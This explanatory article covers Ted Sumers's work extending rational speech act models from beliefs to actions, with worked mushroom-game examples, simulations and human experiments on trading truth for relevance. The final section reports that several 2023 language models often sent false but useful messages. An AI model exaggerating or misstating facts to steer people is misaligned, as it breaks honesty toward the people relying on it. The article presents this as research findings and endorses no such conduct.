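# Ted Sumers on extending rational speech act models from beliefs to actions

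## How do rational speech act models explain what people say?

Ted Sumers is a computer scientist who studies how people use language to influence one another and how machines can learn from what people tell them. Sumers earned a doctorate at Princeton in 2024, according to Princeton University's *Graduate Alumni* list, under Tom Griffiths, a psychologist who builds probabilistic models of human thinking. Sumers is now on the technical staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, according to Griffiths's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). Some of Sumers's work there is on safety. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a way to monitor AI systems that operate computers.

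As a student, Sumers worked with Griffiths, Robert Hawkins and Mark Ho on whether language is mainly a tool for informing others, for shaping what they do, or for some mixture of the two. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) addressed this question in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*. Two later papers listed on ML Anthology's *Sumers, Theodore* page go back to it, one from 2022 on how to talk to an AI so that it learns and one from 2024 on what language models do when honesty and helpfulness conflict. Most of the probabilistic models available for the 2021 work treated informing as the goal.

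Rational speech act models draw on the work of Paul Grice, a British philosopher who lectured in 1967 on how people mean more than they literally say. Grice held that conversation is cooperative and that hearers can presume speakers follow a few maxims. Under the maxim of Quality, speakers should try to say what is true, and not say anything they believe is false or lack evidence for. They should also be relevant (Relation), say as much as the exchange requires and no more (Quantity), and be clear (Manner). Grice came to doubt that Quality was just one maxim among others. The linguist Gunlogson quotes his remark from two decades later: "False information is not an inferior kind of information; it is just not information."

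Hearers use the maxims to infer what a speaker leaves unsaid. Suppose a child tells a parent, "I ate some of the cookies." The sentence is literally true even if the child ate them all. But in that case a cooperative child would have said "all", which takes no more effort, so the parent concludes that some cookies are left. Linguists call this kind of conclusion an implicature.

This reasoning is persuasive but imprecise. Grice's maxims are rules of thumb, so the parent can't use them to calculate how confident to be, or how that confidence should change if this child nearly always finishes the packet. In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which puts numbers on this sort of reasoning.

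### The model, step by step

An RSA model begins with a set of possible states of the world, *w*, and a set of things a speaker could say, *u*. It also needs a prior, P(*w*), which is how likely the listener thinks each state is before anyone speaks.

The bottom layer is a **literal listener**, a modelled listener who takes each utterance at face value. On hearing *u*, this listener crosses out every state in which *u* is false and keeps the rest in their old proportions:

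P_literal(*w* | *u*) ∝ P(*w*) if *u* is true in *w*, and 0 otherwise

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": work out the quantity for every option, then rescale so that the results sum to one.

Next comes a **speaker**, who knows the true state and imagines saying each available sentence to the literal listener. Each sentence gets a score, its utility U, and the speaker chooses by the rule

P_speaker(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(β × U(*u*, *w*))

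Under this rule, called soft-max, a speaker usually picks the best option, sometimes a slightly worse one, and seldom a much worse one, which is roughly how people choose. The number β sets how strongly the speaker prefers better sentences. When β is close to zero, the speaker hardly distinguishes a good sentence from a mediocre one, and as β grows, the speaker comes closer to always choosing the best one.

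The standard utility is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the true state after hearing the sentence:

U(*u*, *w*) = log P_literal(*w* | *u*)

If the sentence leaves the listener certain of the truth, the score is log 1, which is 0. If it leaves the listener in doubt, the score is negative. If it is false, the listener rules out the true state, so the score is minus infinity and the speaker never says it. The formula therefore enforces Quality in its strictest form. It also includes something like Quantity, because when all states are equally likely beforehand, the speaker prefers whichever true message rules out more of them, as the online tutorial *More on speaker utility* points out. Nothing in the formula corresponds to Relation, and Sumers set out to fill that gap.

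On top sits the **pragmatic listener**, a modelled listener who infers what the speaker knows by asking why they chose those words. This is Bayes' rule with the speaker model inside it:

P_pragmatic(*w* | *u*) ∝ P_speaker(*u* | *w*) × P(*w*)

In the cookie example, there are two states, "ate all" and "ate some but not all", which are equally likely in advance, and two possible utterances, "some" and "all". The utility is a logarithm, so when β is 1, exponentiating it gives back the literal listener's probability. The speaker therefore uses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener assigns to the true state after hearing it.

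| What the child ate | Utterance | Literal listener's probability for the truth | Speaker's probability of saying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | "all" | 1 | 2/3 |
| All | "some" | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Some but not all | "some" | 1/2 | 1 |
| Some but not all | "all" | 0 | 0 |

A child who ate everything says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" the other third, while a child who left some food always says "some", the only true option. A parent who hears "some" therefore gives "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4. A literal listener would have stayed at 1/2, so the implicature raises the probability by 1/4.

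The strength of the inference depends on β and on what the parent already believes. With β = 3, a child who ate everything says "all" eight times in nine, and a parent who hears "some" puts the probability of "not all" at 9/10. If the parent starts out 80% sure that the packet is empty, then at β = 1 hearing "some" raises the probability of "not all" only from 20% to 36%. The model turns Grice's reasoning into probabilities, which experimenters can compare with what people say and infer.

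### A cloud and a car

However, the standard speaker model doesn't account for how much a piece of information matters to the listener. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a friend who is about to step into a busy street when the speaker has time to say only one thing. Mentioning a passing cloud can be just as informative as mentioning an oncoming car.

Suppose there may or may not be a cloud overhead, and a car may or may not be coming, which makes four equally likely states. In the true state, there is a cloud and a car is coming. Saying "There's a cloud" rules out two of the four states, so the friend assigns probability 1/2 to the true one. Saying "There's a car" has the same effect. The two utterances therefore have equal utility, and the speaker is equally likely to say either. Changing β doesn't affect this, because β only magnifies differences in utility.

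RSA modellers already had a remedy for this problem, the **question under discussion**. They assume that a conversation addresses some question, and they score the speaker only on whether the listener ends up with the right answer to it. They treat all states that give the same answer as one. If the question is whether a car is coming, "there's a car" leaves the friend certain of the answer and scores 0, while "there's a cloud" leaves the friend giving the right answer a probability of 1/2 and scores log 1/2. The speaker now warns about the car two times in three at β = 1, and eight times in nine at β = 3. Justine Kao and colleagues used such questions in a 2014 model of how people understand numbers that aren't meant literally, and Hawkins had also worked with such questions before joining Sumers on the 2021 paper.

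This helps, but the modeller has to supply the question. If the question is "what is the road like?", a remark about a puddle by the far kerb is as good as a remark about the car. The modeller can narrow it to "is it safe to cross?", but then the modeller has derived the question from what the friend is about to do. The score also still measures beliefs. Sumers and colleagues wanted to score the outcome directly, because the speaker wants the friend to get across safely, whatever the friend does or doesn't know.

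### Valuing words by the decisions they improve

Others had taken this approach for years, partly because of relevance theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson set out in 1986. They proposed replacing Grice's four maxims with a single principle of relevance. In *Truthfulness and relevance*, Wilson and Sperber (2002) argued that hearers do not expect literal truth, and that this is why they accept metaphor, exaggeration and loose talk without complaint.

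Relevance theory did not come with a unit of measurement, and decision theory offered one. Van Rooij's *Relevance and Bidirectional OT* treats conversation as a matter of resolving a decision problem that one of the participants has. A decision problem consists of some possible states with their probabilities, some actions, and a payoff for each action in each state. Prashant Parikh and Robert van Rooij suggested measuring the relevance of a statement by how far it solves the hearer's problem. Benz and van Rooij, in *Optimal Assertions, and what they Implicate*, give a simple version. The value of learning *C* is the expected payoff of the best action once you know *C*:

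Value(*C*) = the largest, over actions *a*, of Σ P(*w* | *C*) × payoff(*a*, *w*)

Their example is Ann, an Italian tourist in Amsterdam, who asks Bob where to buy Italian wine. The central station and the Bijenkorf, a department store, may each have it or not, and all four combinations are equally likely. Ann gets a payoff of 1 if she walks to a place that has wine and 0 otherwise. Without help, her expected payoff is 1/2. If Bob says "at the central station", it rises to 1. If he says "at the central station and at the Bijenkorf", it is still 1, because she only needs to buy wine at one of them.

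In the same conversation, suppose both shops sell wine and Bob knows it. Naming one shop leaves Ann with a probability of 1/2 on the true state, that both sell wine, while naming both makes her certain. The standard RSA speaker is scored on Ann's beliefs, so he tends to give the longer answer, and almost always does when β is high. A speaker scored on Ann's decision has no reason to name both. The two accounts also differ about what Ann infers. If Bob had no reason to give the longer answer, Ann can't treat its absence as a sign that the Bijenkorf has no wine, and intuitively she doesn't. "Some" suggests "not all" in the cookie case, but the shorter answer carries no such suggestion here because the hearer needs the information for a different purpose.

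Measuring usefulness from the hearer's side alone can give the wrong interpretation, though, as Benz and van Rooij show with an example from Grice. Ann is standing by her car and says she is out of petrol. Bob says there is a garage round the corner. Anyone would take Bob to mean that she can get petrol there. But "the garage has petrol" would have been even more useful, so if Ann assumes that Bob has told her the most useful truth available, she has to conclude that the garage has none.

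Benz and van Rooij, building on earlier work by Benz, repair this by working backwards from what Ann will do. If she takes Bob's words at face value, she will walk to the garage. Bob can foresee this and wants her to get petrol, so he would send her there only if the garage could sell her some. Ann can follow the same reasoning and conclude that it can. An RSA model has the same layers: a hearer who updates on the literal meaning, a speaker who anticipates that hearer, and a hearer who reasons back from the speaker's choice. But Benz and van Rooij score an utterance by the payoff of Ann's action, whereas Frank and Goodman score it by the accuracy of her beliefs.

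Gmytrasiewicz (2020) had already linked beliefs and actions in *How to Do Things with Words*, which models agents who plan what to say in the same way as they plan what to do. Messages are valuable for the beliefs they produce, and those beliefs are valuable for the actions they make possible. The agents are selfish and may lie. In one example, a friend gives you a false temperature so that you leave the hotel in a winter coat, but then has to consider that you might not believe them next time. Sumers and colleagues considered the simpler case of a speaker who wants what is good for the listener.

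Sumers and his colleagues criticized both traditions. Nobody can observe a belief, and a belief that never affects what anyone does has no consequences, so accuracy alone is a strange goal. Grice had allowed that his maxims should be broadened to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others". In the other tradition, engineers who build systems that follow spoken commands often map words directly onto actions. That works well for "close the window", but it does much less to explain why a person might say "it's chilly in here" instead, or explain something that the listener will use next week.

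### Why the usual experiments could not decide

Watching people talk in the usual laboratory task doesn't settle the matter, because the task gives the same result either way. It descends from the **Lewis signaling game**, which the American philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker who knows the state of the world sends a signal to a listener who does not. The listener then picks an action, and exactly one action earns a reward. The state of the world determines which action that is, so a listener who knows the state also knows what to do.

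A listener can open one of three doors, and there is £100 behind the red one. The speaker can say "it's the red door" or "it's not the blue one", which leaves two doors. After hearing "it's not the blue one", the listener gives the red door a probability of 1/2, has a 1/2 chance of opening it and can expect £50. Naming the red door raises these to 1, 1 and £100. A speaker will therefore prefer to name the door whether they want the listener to have accurate beliefs, open the right door or get more money. Lying wouldn't help with any of these goals, because a listener with a false belief about where the money is would open the wrong door.

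Reference games, a standard test for RSA models, have this same form, since the speaker describes one object among several and the listener has to pick it out. An RSA model's fit to what people say in such a game is therefore not evidence that they were trying to inform the listener rather than to get the right object chosen. Sumers and colleagues do cite a 2015 comparison of models on reference games, by Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke, as evidence that speakers aim at actions, but the two objectives cannot be distinguished within a Lewis game as they define it. Distinguishing them requires a game in which the listener's options are better or worse by degrees and the speaker can say only part of what matters. Sumers and colleagues designed their own game, the signaling bandit, this way.

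## What changes when a speaker cares about the listener's decisions?

To score a speaker by what the listener goes on to do, a modeller first needs a rule for how the listener chooses. Sumers and colleagues start from the literal listener and add two steps. First the listener works out what each option *a* is worth on average, over all the states *w* that the utterance *u* leaves open:

R_listener(*a*, *u*) = Σ P_literal(*w* | *u*) × R(*a*, *w*), summed over states *w*

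Here R(*a*, *w*) is the reward that option *a* brings in state *w*. The listener then chooses by soft-max from the context *A*, the set of options available at that moment:

P_choice(*a* | *u*, *A*) ∝ exp(β_L × R_listener(*a*, *u*))

Every simulation in the 2021 paper sets β_L to 3. At that value, if one of two options looks one point better than the other, the listener chooses it about 95% of the time.

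### Three speakers

All three speakers know the true state *w* and choose their words by soft-max. They differ only in utility.

- The **belief-oriented speaker** is the standard RSA speaker: U = log P_literal(*w* | *u*).
- The **action-oriented speaker** picks the best option in the context, *a*\*, and tries to get the listener to take it: U = log P_choice(*a*\* | *u*, *A*).
- The **expected-reward speaker** maximises the true value the listener can expect from their own choice: U = Σ P_choice(*a* | *u*, *A*) × R(*a*, *w*), summed over the options in *A*.

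Sumers and colleagues suggest that the action-oriented speaker would tell the friend at the busy street something like "Cross after that car passes!" The expected-reward speaker might say "Look both ways!", which also helps with cars the speaker hasn't seen and at other junctions. The second example goes a little beyond the mathematics, since the speaker in the model knows the whole state of the world, so there are no unseen cars.

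The 2021 paper calls the expected-reward speaker "Combined" because this speaker shapes beliefs in order to improve actions. Two years later, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues used the same word for a weighted sum, λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × truthfulness. The relevance term in that sum is the 2021 paper's entire Combined utility, so the 2021 speaker is the case where λ = 1 and truthfulness has no weight of its own.

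### From one right door to nine mushrooms

To tell these speakers apart, Sumers and colleagues needed a richer decision than a Lewis signaling game offers, so they took one from reinforcement learning, the study of agents who learn from rewards. In a **multi-armed bandit**, a player repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In a **contextual bandit**, each option's payoff depends on its features. An animal that learns "ripe yellow bananas are good", rather than just that one particular banana was good, can use the lesson on the next banana.

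A **signaling bandit** adds a speaker who knows what every feature is worth. The listener doesn't, and must choose. The later papers dress the game up as mushroom picking, with the values that Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a version of the 2023 model in computer code, lists for each colour and texture. A mushroom's reward is the sum of its two features:

| | Green (+2) | Red (0) | Blue (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
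| Spotted (+1) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Solid (0) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Striped (−1) | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The 2021 paper used coloured shapes with the same six values. Its circles correspond to spots and its squares to stripes.

The speaker sends one message, which gives one feature a value from −2 to +2. That makes 30 possible messages, of which six are true. The listener starts out thinking every value is equally likely, so they expect any feature the speaker doesn't mention to be worth 0.

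### One context, worked through

Suppose the listener is looking at a red spotted mushroom worth +1, a red solid one worth 0 and a blue striped one worth −3. The speaker says "spots are +1". The listener now expects the mushrooms to be worth 1, 0 and 0, so their soft-max weights are about 20.1, 1 and 1. The listener takes the spotted mushroom 20.1/22.1, or 91%, of the time and each of the others 4.5% of the time. The true value of the choice is therefore 0.91 × 1 + 0.045 × 0 + 0.045 × (−3), or 0.77 on average.

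| Message | True? | Takes red spotted (+1) | Takes blue striped (−3) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spots are +2" | No | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| "Spots are +1" | Yes | 91% | 4.5% | 0.77 |
| "Blue is −2" | Yes | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| "Green is +2" | Yes | 33% | 33% | −0.67 |
| "Solid is −2" | No | 49.9% | 49.9% | −1.00 |

The best message in the table is false because it exaggerates the value of spots. A listener who chooses a little carelessly still has a 4.5% chance of picking the worst mushroom after hearing the true value, and the exaggeration nearly eliminates that chance. "Green is +2" is true but useless here, because none of the mushrooms in view is green. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mushrooms to illustrate how truth and helpfulness can conflict.

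The belief-oriented speaker rates all true messages equally. Five possible values for each of six features make 15,625 possible worlds, and any true message reduces them to 3,125. This speaker therefore picks one of the six true messages at random, and three of them ("green is +2", "red is 0", "solid is 0") don't help the listener here. On average, the listener gets −0.05.

The other two speakers differ in how they choose between "blue is −2" and "solid is −2". Either message leaves the listener with a 49.9% chance of taking the best mushroom, so the action-oriented speaker values them equally. But "blue is −2" steers the listener away from the −3 mushroom, while "solid is −2" steers them towards it. At the setting in the 2021 paper, the expected-reward speaker is about twenty times as likely to say "blue is −2" as "solid is −2".

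Sumers and colleagues simulated this context. Their action-oriented speaker got the listener to take the best option 74% of the time, for an average reward of 0.456. Their expected-reward speaker did so only 63% of the time, but earned the listener a slightly higher average reward, 0.482, by steering them away from the worst option.

### Three simulations

The first simulation recreates a Lewis game by assigning values to shapes' features. Being green or circular adds 100 to a shape's value, and being blue or square subtracts 100. The listener chooses among one shape worth 200 and two worth 0. The speaker can say only that green, blue, circles or squares are worth 100. Either true message fits both the shape worth 200 and one worth 0, so the listener picks the better one half the time and earns 100 on average. A false message leads them to choose a shape worth 0. All three speakers therefore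 tell the truth every time.

The second simulation uses the nine-option world above and covers all 84 three-option contexts. For each speaker, Sumers and colleagues computed how often the message was true, how often the listener chose the best option, and how much the listener earned in the context the speaker had in mind. They also computed the message's average earnings across all 84 contexts to see whether it was useful in other contexts. In the third simulation, the speaker plans for a single context containing all nine options, and the listener then chooses among three at a time.

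| Simulation | Speaker | True messages | Best option taken | Reward in the context | Reward across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lewis game | All three | 100% | 50% | 100 | – |
| 2. Three options | Belief-oriented | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2. Three options | Action-oriented | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| 2. Three options | Expected-reward | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| 3. All nine options | Belief-oriented | 100% | 50% | – | 0.54 |
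| 3. All nine options | Action-oriented | 44% | 57% | – | 0.75 |
| 3. All nine options | Expected-reward | 53% | 63% | – | 0.95 |

A listener who chose at random would average 0, and one who always chose the best option would average 1.75. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) give this maximum for the same 84 contexts in *How to talk so AI will learn*. With the same β, the expected-reward speaker did better than the action-oriented speaker on every measure, so Sumers and colleagues gave the expected-reward speaker a β of 2 and the action-oriented speaker a β of 3 to narrow the gap.

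Sumers and colleagues interpret the second simulation as a trade-off, in which speakers who care about the listener's immediate decision more than double the listener's reward there, but do so with false messages that serve badly elsewhere. The table clearly shows the gain, but the loss needs more careful interpretation because their score elsewhere, 0.52, is hardly worse than the 0.54 of a speaker who only says true things. That speaker is a weak standard, since it picks true messages at random and a third of them are "red is 0" and "solid is 0", which match what the listener already expected.

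A message that works in one context does harm in others when it gets the sign of a feature's value wrong. Exaggerating a value in the right direction can help. Across all 84 contexts, "spots are +2" earns 0.64 while the truth, "spots are +1", earns 0.56, because spots are good on average and a careless listener chooses them more reliably when their value is overstated. Suppose the choice is between a green striped mushroom (+1), a red solid one (0) and a blue spotted one (−1). "Green is +2" and "stripes are +2" point to the green striped mushroom equally strongly, so the expected-reward speaker has no reason to prefer either message. Elsewhere, the first earns 1.28, while the second, which has the wrong sign, loses 0.64.

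### Does a wider view make speakers truthful?

The third simulation is the most interesting of the three because honesty seems to result from trying to be useful. The expected-reward speaker isn't told to value truth, yet when it has to plan for all nine options, true messages rise from 36% to 53% and the reward across contexts nearly doubles. If that held in general, a listener could get truthful advice from anyone who wished them well and considered a wide enough range of their future decisions.

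At 53%, the speaker is still wrong nearly half the time. Most of the falsehoods come from understating a true and useful fact. By the formula, about 40% of this speaker's messages are "green is +2", which is true, and another 24% are "green is +1", which is too low. The speaker sends these false messages because its choices are noisy, not to manipulate the listener. Sumers and colleagues removed the noise by letting the speaker's β grow without limit, so that the speaker always sends the best message available.

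| Speaker plans for | Speaker (perfect optimiser) | True messages | Best option taken | Reward in the context | Reward across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | Action-oriented | 46% | 94% | 1.63 | 0.69 |
| Three options | Expected-reward | 49% | 94% | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| All nine options | Action-oriented | 50% | 62% | – | 0.96 |
| All nine options | Expected-reward | 100% | 73% | – | 1.28 |

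Only the speaker in the last row is fully truthful, saying "green is +2" every time. The action-oriented speaker is equally likely to say that or the false "spots are +2", because it considers only the listener's chance of taking the green spotted mushroom, the best of the nine, and both messages make that chance one in three. The expected-reward speaker also considers the value of the other mushrooms the listener might take. The listener will almost certainly take a green mushroom after "green is +2", worth 2 on average, and a spotted one after "spots are +2", worth 1 on average.

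So a wider view improves the advice, but the perfect record for truth is due in large part to the scale. Green is worth +2, the highest value a speaker can name, so the speaker can't exaggerate it. If the scale ran to +3, the false message "green is +3" would make the listener slightly more likely to take a green mushroom, and their expected reward over the nine options would rise from 1.985 to 1.999. A perfect optimiser would therefore say something false every time. Spots are worth only +1, so a speaker can exaggerate their value, and in the worked context the perfect optimiser does.

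The result also comes from a single world of nine options, with a listener who believes whatever they hear. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge this assumption about the listener, and note that a pragmatic listener might reason about the speaker's aims and which context the speaker had in mind. A listener who knew that this speaker tended to exaggerate would take "spots are +2" to mean that spots are good, but wouldn't trust the number, so exaggerating would lose much of its benefit. Sumers later studied wary listeners in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024).

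The speaker also faces no penalty for being caught. The game lasts one round, so a guide who gives a tourist a false idea about spots never meets that tourist again. Outside the game, people keep track of who misleads them. In *Relevance Is Socially Rewarded, But Not at the Price of Accuracy*, Altay and Mercier (2020) ran two online experiments with 801 people on how they judge sources of information. They found that people reward sources for being relevant, but not if they sacrifice accuracy. A social penalty for misleading others could keep a speaker truthful even with a narrow view of the listener's future, but the 2021 utilities don't include one. Sumers and colleagues presented the simulations as a first step and called for experiments with people.

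### What makes an explanation good

The expected-reward utility has since turned up in philosophy, where the usefulness of a true statement is the main concern. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from the fact that most events have many causes, and that people nonetheless find some explanations much better than others. They treat an answer to a "why?" question as a message about causes, and its speaker as an expected-reward speaker who also prefers to save effort. An explanation is then good to the extent that it improves the listener's choices:

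Goodness = expected reward after hearing the explanation − expected reward without it

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether the fire needed only the thatch, only the drought, both, or either one. He considers these four possibilities equally likely. His roof is also thatched, and he is deciding whether to replace it. Replacing it has a payoff of 0, while keeping it has a payoff of +1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise. In fact, a fire needs both thatch and drought, and Alice can mention one of them.

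Each answer rules out one possibility, so they are equally informative, and a belief-oriented Alice would have no preference. But "Because the roof was thatched" is more useful for Bob's decision, because it rules out the one case in which he should keep his roof, while "Because there was a drought" rules out a case in which he should replace it. If Bob takes her words at face value and chooses by soft-max with β = 1, he replaces the roof 62% of the time with no explanation, 73% after hearing about the thatch, and 58% after hearing about the drought. He would therefore be better off with no explanation than with the drought one, even though it is true.

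The example depends on Bob choosing somewhat erratically. If he always chose the option that looked better to him, he would replace the roof whatever Alice said, even if she said nothing, because three of his four starting possibilities count against thatch. Both explanations would then have a goodness of zero, which is an odd result for "because the roof was thatched".

Many people who ask "why?" aren't facing a decision like whether to replace a roof, so Harding and colleagues supply one. In their "manipulation game", the listener imagines other ways things might have been and picks one factor to change, scoring a point whenever the change would alter the outcome. The reasoning is the same as in planning for nine mushrooms instead of three. A speaker who doesn't know which choice the listener will face does best by describing what generally makes a difference. Harding and colleagues argue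 that several familiar features of good explanations follow from this without further assumptions. For example, good explanations tend to cite causes the listener didn't already know. If Bob already knows that droughts cause fires, hearing it again can't improve his choices, but hearing about the thatch can.

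## Do people, and language models, put truth before usefulness?

Grice regarded truthfulness as a basic norm that speakers need an excuse to break. Wilson and Sperber thought that hearers expect relevance instead, and the way people tell the time supports their view. Jean-Baptiste Van der Henst, Laure Carles and Dan Sperber reported in 2002 that people often round the time to a multiple of five minutes. But Liu and colleagues note that people give the exact time if the person asking is setting a watch. At 3:08, the false answer "ten past three" is a bad one only if two minutes matter to the person asking.

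In 2023, Sumers and colleagues answered that speakers care about both, with a weight, λ, dividing their concern between the two:

U(*u*) = λ × relevance(*u*) + (1 − λ) × truthfulness(*u*) − cost(*u*)

Relevance is what the expected-reward speaker in the 2021 paper maximises. Truthfulness is +1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. Cost is the effort of producing and understanding the message. The standard RSA speaker never says anything false, but this model allows false messages and penalises them.

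### Telling the time

Suppose it is 3:08, and someone with a 3:30 train asks the time to decide whether to get a coffee first. "3:08" and "ten past three" lead them to the same decision, so the two answers are equally relevant. The exact answer scores 2 × (1 − λ) points higher because it is true, which is 0.9 points if λ is 0.55. The speaker will round only if "ten past three" saves more effort than that, such as 1 point's worth.

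Now suppose the other person is setting a watch, so the exact time is worth 2 points more to them than the rounded one. The exact answer's lead grows to 0.9 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.0, which is more than the effort saved by rounding, so the speaker says "3:08".

The cost term therefore gives speakers a reason to round, and equal relevance only removes an objection to rounding. This fits Wilson and Sperber's account, which defines relevance partly by how little effort an utterance takes to process.

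With the same point values, a speaker who cares only about truth (λ = 0) gives both listeners the exact time, while one who cares only about relevance (λ = 1) rounds for the traveller and gives the watch-setter the exact time, as people do. The way people tell the time is therefore evidence that they care about relevance, but it can't show whether they also care about truth.

### Questions as decisions

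In the 2023 account, a question under discussion might also come from a decision problem. Linglib, a library on Hawkins's site that restates linguistic theories in a language for machine-checked proofs, attributes to Sumers and colleagues the result that every such question has an equivalent decision problem. For example, if the listener has to bet on the answer and wins 1 point for being right, a speaker who wants the listener to win will favour whichever message best answers the question. If the question is "what exactly is the state of the world?", accuracy itself becomes a decision problem, and the belief-oriented speaker is helping the listener with a bet that can be won only by identifying the exact state.

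The reverse doesn't hold. A question only sorts states by whether they share an answer, but in a decision some mistakes can be worse than others. "Which five-minute mark is nearest?" has different answers at 3:07 and 3:08 and the same answer at 3:08 and 3:12, but someone setting a watch would much rather be one minute off than four.

A modeller who knows the listener's decision no longer has to invent the question, though somebody still has to know the decision.

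### Useful lies and useless truths

To find out whether truth has a weight of its own, an experimenter needs messages that are false but useful, or true but useless. The mushroom game has plenty of both. In the patch with a red spotted mushroom (+1), a red solid one (0) and a blue striped one (−3), and with costs at zero, four of the messages have these utilities:

| Message | Truthfulness | Relevance | Utility at λ = 0.35 | At λ = 0.55 | At λ = 0.85 |
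|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spots are +1" | +1 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| "Blue is −2" | +1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| "Green is +2" | +1 | −0.67 | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| "Spots are +2" | −1 | 0.99 | −0.30 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

A speaker prefers the exaggeration "spots are +2" to the useless truth about green once λ exceeds about 0.55. The speaker prefers it to the true statement "spots are +1" only when λ exceeds about 0.90, because exaggerating adds just 0.21 to the listener's expected reward. Between those two values, the speaker ranks the useful truth first, the exaggeration second and the useless truth last.

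### What people did

Sumers and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants played a guide who tells tourists about mushrooms. The researchers shuffled which colours and textures had which values. In the free-choice experiment, guides could send any of 30 messages. In the other, they saw a single message and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. Some guides received neutral instructions, and others received instructions that favoured truth or relevance.

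The slider task makes people choose between truth and usefulness, which they can usually avoid when choosing freely what to say. In the patch above, "red is +1" is false, but it steers the tourist away from the blue mushroom and raises their expected reward from −0.67, the average for a random pick, to 0.41. If silence scores zero for truthfulness, a guide should say it when λ is above about 0.48. "Spots are +1" is true, but in a patch with a blue spotted mushroom (−1), a red solid one (0) and a green striped one (+1), it lowers the tourist's expected reward from 0 to −0.86, so a guide should keep quiet if λ is above about 0.54.

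In the free-choice experiment, guides tried to be both truthful and relevant. When the two goals conflicted in the slider task, guides were more willing to send a false message the more useful it was, so they weren't following a fixed ranking.

Linglib lists the fitted weights. In the free-choice experiment, λ was 0.35 for guides with truth-biased instructions, 0.55 for those with neutral ones and 0.85 for those with relevance-biased ones. In the slider task, the weights were 0.15, 0.75 and 0.90, in the same order. Small differences between these numbers are not very reliable, because Linglib's README describes the project as an experiment, and the fitting procedure that Liu and colleagues adopted from the human study tests λ only in steps of 0.05. The order of the weights is more reliable, because Liu and colleagues also report that people give more weight to whichever value the instructions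 favour.

Neutral guides put more weight on relevance in the slider task, where they had only one message to consider, perhaps because a guide with 30 messages to choose from can usually find one that is both true and useful, and so seldom reveals which value they would give up. In the slider task they leaned towards usefulness, but with a relevance weight of 0.75 they still would not prefer "spots are +2" to "spots are +1" if they could say either.

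Neither utility fully explains the guides' choices in the free-choice experiment. According to Linglib, guides also tended to prefer messages with positive values. The model can represent this preference as a higher cost for negative messages, so guides would choose "blue is −2" less often than its usefulness alone would predict.

### What the weight measures

The model measures usefulness in mushroom points and truth on a scale from −1 to +1, with no fixed conversion between them, so a λ of 0.55 doesn't show that people care slightly more about usefulness than about truth. If the experimenters had counted every point as two, the same choices would have given a λ of about 0.38. Comparing the weights is informative when the mushrooms are the same and the instructions or speakers differ.

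Linglib draws a stronger conclusion, that relevance theory predicts λ = 1 and that the data falsify it. This holds only if relevance means the value of the listener's immediate choice. Relevance theory defines it as the balance between an utterance's cognitive effects, such as the conclusions a hearer can draw from it, and the effort of processing it. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* also measures relevance by how much a response changes the listener's beliefs, and treats practical relevance separately. By that standard, "green is +2" is as informative to a tourist as "spots are +1", even when no green mushroom is in sight. A guide who says it may be trying to be relevant in a sense that the 2023 model counts only as truthfulness.

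The truthfulness term could also reflect motives other than valuing truth for its own sake. The speaker might care about the tourist's later choices or, given Altay and Mercier's results, want to be trusted. Either motive would bring λ below 1 even in a speaker who cared only about consequences.

The truth score is also crude, because it gives "Spots are +2" and "Spots are −2" the same −1, although most people would call only one of them a serious lie. If guides consider a small exaggeration nearly true, the fitted λ overstates how much truth they are willing to give up.

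The score also doesn't measure how much a true message conveys. In the cookie example, "some" and "all" are both true if the child has eaten everything. A speaker with λ = 0 therefore has no reason to prefer "all", and a listener can no longer infer "not all" from "some". That speaker matches the standard RSA speaker in the mushroom game only because every true message there rules out the same number of possible worlds.

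Finally, the guide can see the tourist's options, but a speaker can rarely see the options of a stranger who asks for the time. Unless the stranger mentions a watch, the speaker has to guess why they want to know.

### Seven language models from 2023

Liu and colleagues gave the same tasks to seven language models, all since replaced by newer ones. The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. They produced 30 responses for each patch, and the researchers fitted λ to the results. In the free-choice task, a guide who picked messages at random would be truthful 20% of the time.

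| Model | λ, direct answer | λ, with reasoning | True messages, direct answer | True messages, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 41% | 56% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.68 | 0.90 | 59% | 57% |
| Mixtral | 0.55 | 0.65 | 63% | 55% |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.50 | 0.85 | 91% | 57% |

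Llama 2 Chat and Mixtral Instruct are versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral that developers trained further on human preferences. This training made both families more truthful and more helpful when the models answered directly.

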